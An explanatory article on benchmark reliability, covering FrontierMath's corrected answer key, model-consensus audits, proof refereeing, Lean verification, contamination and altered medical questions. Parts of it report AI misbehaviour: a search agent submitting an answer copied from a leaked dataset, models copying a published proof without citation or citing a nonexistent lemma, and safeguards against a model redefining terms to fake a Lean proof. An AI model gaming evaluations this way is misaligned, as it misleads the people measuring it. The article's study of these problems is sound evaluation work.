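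FrontierMath consists of original problems by professional mathematicians. Tiers 1–3, which originally had 300 problems, range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. All but twelve of the problems are unpublished, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of them.

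A model can run Python code during the test. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets either full credit or none. The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, so the chance of guessing correctly is less than 1%, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the AI consultancy Digital Applied.

Answers that are hard to guess are also hard to check by eye. A mathematician will see that a probability of 1.3 must be wrong, but not that a twelve-digit number is off by one.

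Other experts vetted the problems before they were used to test models. Digital Applied reports that early human reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. If the reviewers checked a representative sample, they caught only about 1 in 8 of the faulty problems in it.

The most reliable check is for a second mathematician to solve the problem without seeing the answer, but few people can do that quickly. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty very strong mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams. They had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved 35%, so no team solved about 15 of the questions. More time would have helped, but if each problem takes one working day, having two people independently solve all 350 would take 700 days of work.

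Reading the writer's solution is much faster, but it can lead a reviewer to miss a fault in the problem. Suppose a problem asks how many different necklaces someone can make from six beads in two colours. The answer is 14 if rotated copies count as the same necklace, and 13 if flipped copies do too. A reviewer who reads a solution that considers only rotations learns what the writer meant and may not notice that the question doesn't specify it. Someone who sees only the question may well answer 13.

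### The 2026 review

By early 2026, models could solve enough of FrontierMath to help check its answer key. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, every model had solved less than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong.

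On May 11, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before changing any scores. It released version 2 on June 12.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
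| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, about 30 more than the third of the original set flagged in May, so the later stages of the review must have found more errors. It removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems, compared with 4% of the faulty ones in Tiers 1–3, possibly because fewer people can repair a research-level problem.

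Epoch AI's announcements don't name the models that raised the flags or describe how people confirmed those flags. As in the physics audit, a reviewer might have accepted a model's wrong derivation. The risk is smaller if the model points to a particular fault. A mathematician can check in minutes whether a minus sign disappeared between two lines, even if solving the whole problem would take days. If the model only reports a different final answer, the mathematician has to do much more work.

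Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and says that all scores rose but the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The old scores greatly understated how close strong models were to the highest achievable score, because only about 57% of the original Tier 1–3 problems were sound. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. If all of its accepted answers were to sound problems, it had solved about 87% of those problems.

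The corrections may not explain all of GPT-5.5's improvement on Tier 4. Digital Applied, which takes some of its figures from a secondary leaderboard, reports that the model's score rose from about 35% to 72.5%. On the unpublished problems, that means 17 of 48 before and about 30 of 41 after. But Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, its total would have been 29. Different settings or chance variation between runs probably contributed.

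### When models agree against the answer key

One way to find suspicious answer keys is to give a test to several models and look for questions where they all choose the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, did this with MMLU, the broad academic test that HLE was meant to succeed. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their results.

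Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. An expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found the key wrong on 34 of these. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found the key wrong on 29 and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong on all 63 resolved questions, and the models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an answer that differed from both the models' answer and the key.

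One of the 69 questions was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect America's net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both would fall. All twelve models correctly answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. GDP includes what Americans spend, minus imports, so the purchase adds and subtracts the same amount.

The 34 cases from MMLU-Redux are the stronger evidence, because its reviewers judged them in a separate project. When Yue and Vance judged the other 35, they presumably knew that twelve models had rejected the answer key.

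Their method also misses many errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 answer keys among the questions tested, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of them (40%). If the method catches the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply about 158 in total, nearly 3% of the questions. The two reviews together have found 114 wrong keys.

The check misses a wrong key if even one model disagrees with the others. Yue and Vance could catch more errors by requiring only ten or eleven models to agree, but they would also get more false alarms. No threshold will help if the models give the same wrong answer as the key. They may reproduce the question writer's misconception, or they may have memorised the wrong answer, since MMLU has been public for years.

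False alarms were rare on MMLU because current models seldom get its sound questions wrong. False alarms could be common on harder tests, since models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors had been unrelated.

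Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, the answer key is wrong for 50 of them, and three models each answer 90% of the questions correctly. If the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, all three will choose the same wrong answer to a correctly keyed question with probability 0.1³ × 1/9, or about once in 9,000 questions. So when all three agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is almost always wrong.

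Now suppose that when one model is wrong, each of the others has a 50% chance of also being wrong and, if it is, a 70% chance of choosing the same wrong option. The expected number of false alarms is then 950 × 0.1 × 0.35², or about 12, which is roughly a quarter of all alarms. If the models were right only half the time, there would be about 58 false alarms and 6 real ones.

Medical tests show a similar pattern. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at questions on which all eight candidate answers from language models agreed. According to the answer keys, 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, a medical exam set, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. Some of those keys may be wrong, and some of the models had only 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. But agreement among weak models on hard questions is poor evidence against a key.

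Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the larger of two Qwen models made errors more like those of a model from Google's Gemma family than those of the smaller Qwen model. The study was small, so this may not hold for the strongest models.

Another approach is to have a second reviewer defend the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical questions, most of which other models had disagreed on or failed to solve. The model was given the key but not the other models' answers, and it flagged 136 questions. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, upheld 125 of the flags. There were 94 questions that no model had solved and on which at least eight of twelve models agreed on a different answer. The reviewer upheld flags on 59 of these, so even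 this model-run audit did not simply follow the majority.

However, telling a model to argue the other side may add little independence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling a model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14–26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Giving an auditor new evidence is therefore more useful than giving it a new role, though most of the wrong answers still didn't change.

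People still have to look at the individual questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three GPQA Diamond questions on which models disagreed with the answer key. Independent evidence suggested that the key was wrong for one question, another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

### Refereeing whole proofs

FrontierMath's grader checks only the final answer, whereas First Proof, a project by four US-based mathematicians, has experts referee the whole proof. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, each checked by another expert before the test.

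The systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 to assess them. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could rate it as essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

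Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that needed at most minor revisions. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that combines several companies' models, did best. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives its score as "six or seven" because some solutions were borderline. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, solved four or five.

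Referees could disagree even about a correct proof. One referee described ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem as essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The organisers read the reports and decided on minor revisions.

Referees catch flaws in a solution that a final-answer grader can't. One system's solution to a probability problem relied on a lemma, or intermediate result, that the referees disproved with a counterexample. The solution presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the cited papers do not appear to contain it. Another problem asked only whether a certain geometric object is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point, so a random guess would be right half the time. The people who wrote the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove a property that every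 contractible object has before they found a counterexample.

A proof can pass without being original. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them copied even the labels in his paper but didn't cite it. The referees passed these proofs because the mathematics was correct, but Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected such work. On another problem, about random differential equations, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof that used a new approach.

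The main drawback of refereeing is the labour. Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, refereeing each model's proofs for all 338 FrontierMath problems would take more than 500 days. Running each system on the ten problems cost between $117 and $4,799. Mohammed Abouzaid, who helped to conceive the project, counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among its main findings, Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The AI systems often explained routine steps at length and skipped over the difficult ones, which a referee most needs to see.

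In the third batch, released in October 2026, wrong solutions could lose marks, while blank ones and honest partial results scored zero for correctness. A system could therefore lose marks for wasting the referees' time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The problems and marking rules had changed, so the rise in scores from the second batch doesn't measure progress precisely.

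### Letting a program check the proof

Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language that a program can check. In Lean, the most widely used such system for research mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof or judge whether an argument sounds convincing.

Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean in *FrontierMath Erdős* to test models on problems with no answer key. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of problems posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he selected the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean.

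GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Two of the five results contradicted experts' expectations. Erdős asked how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property. He conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. It also proved that certain infinite graphs do not exist, though Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that they did. A benchmark that used the experts' expectations as its answer key would have marked both results wrong.

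A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated theorem, the model has not redefined any term in the theorem, and the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator also runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, isolated from the model's own files. Without these checks, a model could redefine "prime" to make a conjecture trivial, or assume the conjecture as an axiom. An accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checking software.

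Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. One conjecture in the set is that there is a whole number n greater than 24 such that m + τ(m) ≤ n + 2 for every positive m below n, where τ(m) is the number of divisors of m. The number 24 meets the condition, because the largest value of m + τ(m) for m below 24 is 26. If someone left out "greater than 24" when translating the conjecture into Lean, a model could prove the statement by giving 24 as the example. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be open.

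Ambiguous wording has caused trouble in practice. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741, which concerns the density of a set of numbers. Density has several definitions, and the agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another. The claim is still open under a third.

For FrontierMath Erdős, contributors to a Google DeepMind library had already formalised 50 of the conjectures. Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that these may still contain errors and says it is seeking further expert review. Checking 68 short statements is far less work than refereeing proofs, and no one has to repeat it for each new model.

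Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a model look weaker than it is. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before formalising it. The 3% score is best read as a lower bound on the share of these problems that GPT-6 Astra could solve for $300 each.

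Most empirical science has no equivalent of the kernel, because its claims don't follow from axioms. Given the equilibrium ratio and the ideal gas law, Lean could check the earlier derivation that adding nitrogen under a piston can reduce the amount of ammonia, but it could not check the value of K at 450 °C or whether the gases still behave ideally at 200 atmospheres. Chemists have to measure these, and later measurements may correct earlier ones.

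Programs can still check parts of a scientific answer. For example, a program can count the atoms in a proposed molecule and confirm that each forms a permissible number of bonds. But somebody has to try the proposed synthesis to find out whether it produces the molecule.

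## Leaked questions and answers in training data and in web search

Faulty answer keys usually lower a strong model's score, but leaked questions raise the score of any model that has memorised the answer key, even where the key is wrong.

### Four things called contamination

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of "contamination". Researchers often use the word for any of four different situations, all of which the ammonia question can illustrate.

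- The exact item. The training data include the question about the sealed vessel, along with the answer "more".
- A paraphrase or the source. The training data include the same question in other words, or the textbook page or research paper on which the writer based it.
- Similar questions. The developer trains the model on thousands of other equilibrium problems, perhaps because they resemble the test.
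- Search during the test. The model has web access and finds a page that gives the question and its answer.

Exposure to the exact question and answer weakens a claim of understanding the most, because the system can then answer correctly from recall alone. Exposure to a paraphrase that includes the answer weakens the claim nearly as much.

Reading the source behind a question is different from seeing the question and its answer. Chemists also learn from textbooks and papers, and that doesn't count against their knowledge. If a model has read a paper and can apply its findings to a new case, it has learned some chemistry. But a question based on that paper can no longer show that the model could have predicted the result.

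Practice on similar questions is a form of coaching, so it misleads only if the marks improve and nothing else does.

Search can also be legitimate. An agent that looks up the equilibrium constant K at 450 °C is doing what a chemist would do, but one that finds the ammonia question on a flashcard site is copying the answer. In both cases, the score measures the model and the search engine together.

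### Finding the answer during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They logged every web page the agents retrieved, then used a program to flag any address on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, that contained the benchmark's name.

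The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face require users to request access, but other people had uploaded open copies. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different one in a copy of the dataset and submitted that instead.

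Agents might find leaked copies more often for certain kinds of question, so comparing accuracy on leaked questions with accuracy on the rest could be misleading. Han and colleagues therefore reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. These questions made up 3.4% of HLE, so the leaks added about half a point to the overall score (0.034 × 15). That is less than the standard error of a 25% score on 2,500 questions, which is about 0.9 points.

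Half a point is probably too low an estimate of all search leaks, because the program missed copies on other sites. To look for these, the team limited searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Leaks may explain some of that drop, but the date limit also excludes new research that an agent could properly use. GPQA scores hardly changed under any of the restrictions, even with no search.

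Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests, but a later study shows that this did not protect them from leaks elsewhere. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the pages that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited for 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For 60 of the questions, the agent had visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

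Most of that study concerns another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks. The share of questions for which it found a leaked answer ranged from about 1% on MedXpertQA to 24% on MedMCQA, an older set from Indian entrance exams. On MedMCQA it answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.4 points to its score.

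Wang and colleagues say that leaks can raise scores by up to 4%, based on 149 medical questions from HLE. This matches the gap between two of the agent's scores: 24.8% on all the questions, and 20.8% on those where no suspicious web address appeared in the search results. But the agent found the actual answer to only three questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may exist because the questions that led to suspicious addresses were easier for the agent anyway.

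The study also shows that a leak can be hard to define. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. This makes the test useless for measuring how well the model answers without searching, but a doctor with the same question would also be right to look for the article.

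### Detecting leaks in training data from outside

Search agents leave logs of the pages they retrieve, but developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data. Outsiders have to infer what a model was trained on, and every method for doing this can fail.

The oldest approach is to look for overlapping text. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes using Bing to find test questions that appear word for word online with their answers, then checking whether they are in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Overlap shows that a model could have seen a question, but not that it did or that it remembers the answer. This approach also misses paraphrased questions.

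Estimates of contamination depend heavily on the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a web search found contamination in 13.8% of MMLU questions, and in 18.1% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. When the same project tested whether models could reconstruct the questions, 72.5% showed signs of memorisation.

Another approach uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The model assigns a probability pᵢ to each token given the ones before it, and the perplexity of a text with t tokens is

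exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ).

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Unusually low perplexity on a test question suggests that the question was in the model's training data, but a question written in stock phrases will also have low perplexity.

Benchmark authors can also put a canary string, a unique marker, in their files so that developers can exclude any document that contains it. But people who repost a benchmark can delete the marker, and Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with it removed.

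Fresh parallel tests compare a model's score on old questions with its score on new ones of the same kind. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the training cutoff dates of OpenAI's GPT models as a natural experiment. The models' success on programming and mathematics problems was related to when a problem came out and how often it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the team took as strong evidence of contamination. However, a model may also score lower on new questions because they are harder.

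The most direct evidence of a leak is a model that reproduces test questions from memory. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out its full text, all its options and the correct answer, none of which was in the input.

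Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set (34.6%) from memory. The other three models reproduced none, though this doesn't prove that the questions were absent from their training data. In a programming benchmark, ERNIE also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original file.

ERNIE scored 59.2% on GPQA under ordinary scoring and 32.8% when Qin and colleagues gave it no credit for the recited questions. The second figure underestimates its ability, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those questions without having memorised them. It scored about 50% on the 293 questions it did not recite, and the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set. If the recited questions were of average difficulty, memorised answers therefore probably added about 9 points to ERNIE's score rather than 26. ERNIE also got about a quarter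 of the recited questions wrong when it had to answer them directly, so memorising a question does not guarantee a correct answer.

Qin and colleagues distinguish such leaks from training that targets a benchmark without using its questions. To look for this kind of training, they compared two models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which could account for some of the drop. Both models still solved most of the altered tasks, and memorised solutions alone would not explain that.

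### BrainBench and the prediction of new results

A benchmark can also avoid leaks by asking about results newer than the model. BrainBench was an early attempt to do this in neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", while keeping the abstract coherent. The task was to pick the original, so random guessing would score about 50%.

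The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% when counting only answers from the fifth who rated themselves most expert on each item. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and treated the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, so the models did not write an answer. By this measure the models, including some with only 7 billion parameters, averaged 81.4%.

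A model trained on a published abstract would predict its text better, even if it had learned no neuroscience. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, with how far zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink it. Text that compresses poorly but has low perplexity is probably memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. Models also did no better on abstracts from January 2023 than on those from October, although the earlier papers were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.

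For the models whose training data the researchers knew, the compression check's results for texts in the data overlapped heavily with its results for texts outside it. The check can therefore detect a famous speech that appears in the data many times, but may miss a paper that appears once.

Later work gave better evidence against leaks. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, so the data ended before the journal published the test abstracts. A model with 124 million parameters matched the experts, and one with 774 million beat them.

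They then trained the same models on papers with the characters in reverse order. These models did about as well on BrainBench when the test abstracts were also reversed. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for text with its tokens reversed. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models can find patterns in any sufficiently structured input, and that the models' success is not evidence that they process language as people do.

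It is less clear what this means for understanding. Reversing a paper removes no information, so a model could still learn from it which brain regions respond to fear. But the fact that such small models can match specialists suggests that a test-taker can do well on BrainBench by learning how neuroscience results usually turn out, without being able to explain any of them. The models in the original study performed much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they did use the context. However, the study did not change an experiment's design so that a different result became correct. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (Zador, 2026) compares prediction without understanding to the epicycles that astronomers relied on for a thousand years.

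Newer benchmarks require more than a choice between two abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers that came out after March 2025. Some require a number or a written prediction. Models scored 14–26%, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident.

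SciPredict tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the strongest. The training data of newer models probably includes many of the papers behind its questions, so a higher score on the same questions could come from better prediction or from recall.

### New and private questions

Regularly replacing questions solves this problem for a time. *LatestEval* (2023) and *AntiLeakBench* (2024) describe ways to generate questions automatically from recent texts or newly changed facts. These methods are cheap, but they suit reading comprehension and factual recall better than specialised science. SciPredict cost $336,000, or about $830 per question, and keeping it fresh would mean paying that again every year or two. Scores from different years would also come from different questions. Reusing old questions is cheaper, but models are more likely to have seen them already.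 Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38.2% took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Authors can instead keep their questions private, as with CritPt and most of FrontierMath. This prevents people from reposting them, but someone still has access. For FrontierMath, that includes a developer whose models are tested on the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch AI can test any company's models but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about.

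The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the FrontierMath problems and solutions before it announced its o3 model in December 2024. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing.

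OpenAI said then that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for differences from OpenAI's results, including OpenAI's use of more computing power, different software around the model and a different subset of problems. The gap is not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because a model that had memorised them should have done well in both tests. High scores are also possible without OpenAI's access, since Claude Fable 5, which scored highest on the corrected version in June 2026, comes from a competitor.

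Still, outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI kept the agreement. They don't have the questions, so they can't search for them online, measure a model's perplexity on them or recognise one if a model recites it. Epoch AI can compare scores on the holdout set with scores on the other problems, but 50 problems are too few to reveal a small leak. For a model that solves about half of each set, the gap would need to be roughly 15 points to be statistically significant. Testing a model on the company's servers also sends the company the problems, though not the answers.

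Keeping a benchmark's problems and answers private can also hide mistakes. Before the 2026 review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Publishing the problems and answers might have exposed these errors sooner, but it would also have given every developer the answers.

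Unsolved problems, like those described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, avoid this dilemma because nobody has an answer to leak, but each problem does so only until someone publishes a solution.

### Leaks compared with wrong answer keys

The measured effects of leaks are often smaller than those of faulty questions, but they vary much more between models.

| Benchmark | Leaks | Faulty questions or answers |
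|---|---|---|
| HLE | Search agents found copies of 3.4% of questions, worth about 0.5 points | Experts dispute about 15% of answers; repairs raised scores by 8–12 points |
| GPQA | One base model recited 35% of the main set, worth about 9 points; three others recited none | Estimates for Diamond mostly range from 3% to 8% |
| MMLU | 13.8% of questions contaminated according to a web search; effect on scores unclear | Nearly 3% of answers wrong |
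| FrontierMath | No measurement by outsiders | 42% of problems corrected or removed |

For HLE and FrontierMath, wrong answers in the key are a larger known problem than leaks. For GPQA, it depends on the model. Leaks can distort a ranking more than a faulty key does, because a leak helps only the models exposed to it, while a faulty key affects every model. Among the four base models, ERNIE had the highest average score over 20 benchmarks but fell to last place when it got no credit for recited questions, although that adjustment penalises it too heavily.

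Wrong answer keys can also help to expose leaks. In the HLE question about four stars, the original key gave −√2 for a quantity that can't be negative. A model could reach the same answer by making the same arithmetic slip as the question's writer, but a model that often matches wrong keys has probably had access to them. Testers who correct a benchmark could therefore keep the old answers and count how often each model gives them.

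## Medical and conceptual questions changed to test understanding

Testers can change questions to look for answers that come from recall or familiarity, even when they can't see a model's training data. They alter a question in a way that shouldn't affect someone who understands it but should mislead someone who only recognises it. Then they give models both versions and compare the results for each pair.

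Comparing each question with its changed version makes even a small set of questions informative. If b questions go from right to wrong after the change and c go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, where n is the number of pairs. McNemar's test, the usual one for such data, uses only the questions whose result changed to test whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If eight questions go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the probability of a split this uneven by chance, in either direction, is 2/2⁸, or 0.8%.

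It is harder to find a change that leaves the question just as easy for someone who understands it. For instance, a chemist who understands equilibrium well could still get the piston version of the ammonia question wrong.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Scores on ordinary medical multiple-choice questions no longer distinguish the stronger models from one another. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna all scored between 94% and 97% on 1,273 questions.

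Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether scores like these reflect reasoning. They took 100 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked all 100 and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68, which became the test set.

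*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen whose CT scan shows a dilated, inflamed appendix. The original options are appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), pancreatitis and diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The altered version replaces appendicitis with "none of the above". A doctor who has read the scan will notice that the diagnosis is missing, but a test-taker who goes by general resemblance may choose diverticulitis, which also causes abdominal pain.

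Bedi and colleagues told all six models to reason step by step before answering. The table gives correct answers out of 68.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 (8.8 points) |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 (16.2 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 (26.5 points) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 (33.8 points) |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 (36.8 points) |
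| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 (38.2 points) |

The middle three rows of the table may be mislabelled, since the article's text lists drops of 18 for GPT-4o, 23 for Claude and 25 for Gemini. The limits of all the table's confidence intervals are also whole multiples of 1/74, which suggests that Bedi and colleagues calculated them from 74 questions rather than 68. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern, in which every model did worse and the two built to reason at length had the smallest drops. The smallest, six questions for DeepSeek-R1, is only just significant, and by an exact McNemar test it would be significant only if no answers had changed from wrong to right.

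Bedi and colleagues interpret a drop as a sign of pattern matching because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. But the new format might be harder for anyone, and they did not test people on it. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The students lost 32% of their correct answers, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-R1, 17% for o3-mini, and between 30% and 47% for the other four models.

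The comparison is rough because the students sat a different exam and knew less of the material than the models did, but it shows that people's scores can also drop sharply. Someone who half knows a subject will often choose the option that seems most likely, and removing the right answer reveals this.

Tam and colleagues ran their own version on 28 models, using questions from MMLU, the broad academic test. Unlike Bedi and colleagues, they included a control in which "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead of the right one. Scores in the control stayed close to the originals, so the presence of the phrase alone does not lower them. Models tend not to choose the phrase even when it is correct, and how often they choose it depends on the wording. When the right option read "Answer not found", GPT-4o mini chose it 38% of the time, compared with 49% for a version stating that none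 of the options was correct, a difference that knowledge of the subject can't explain.

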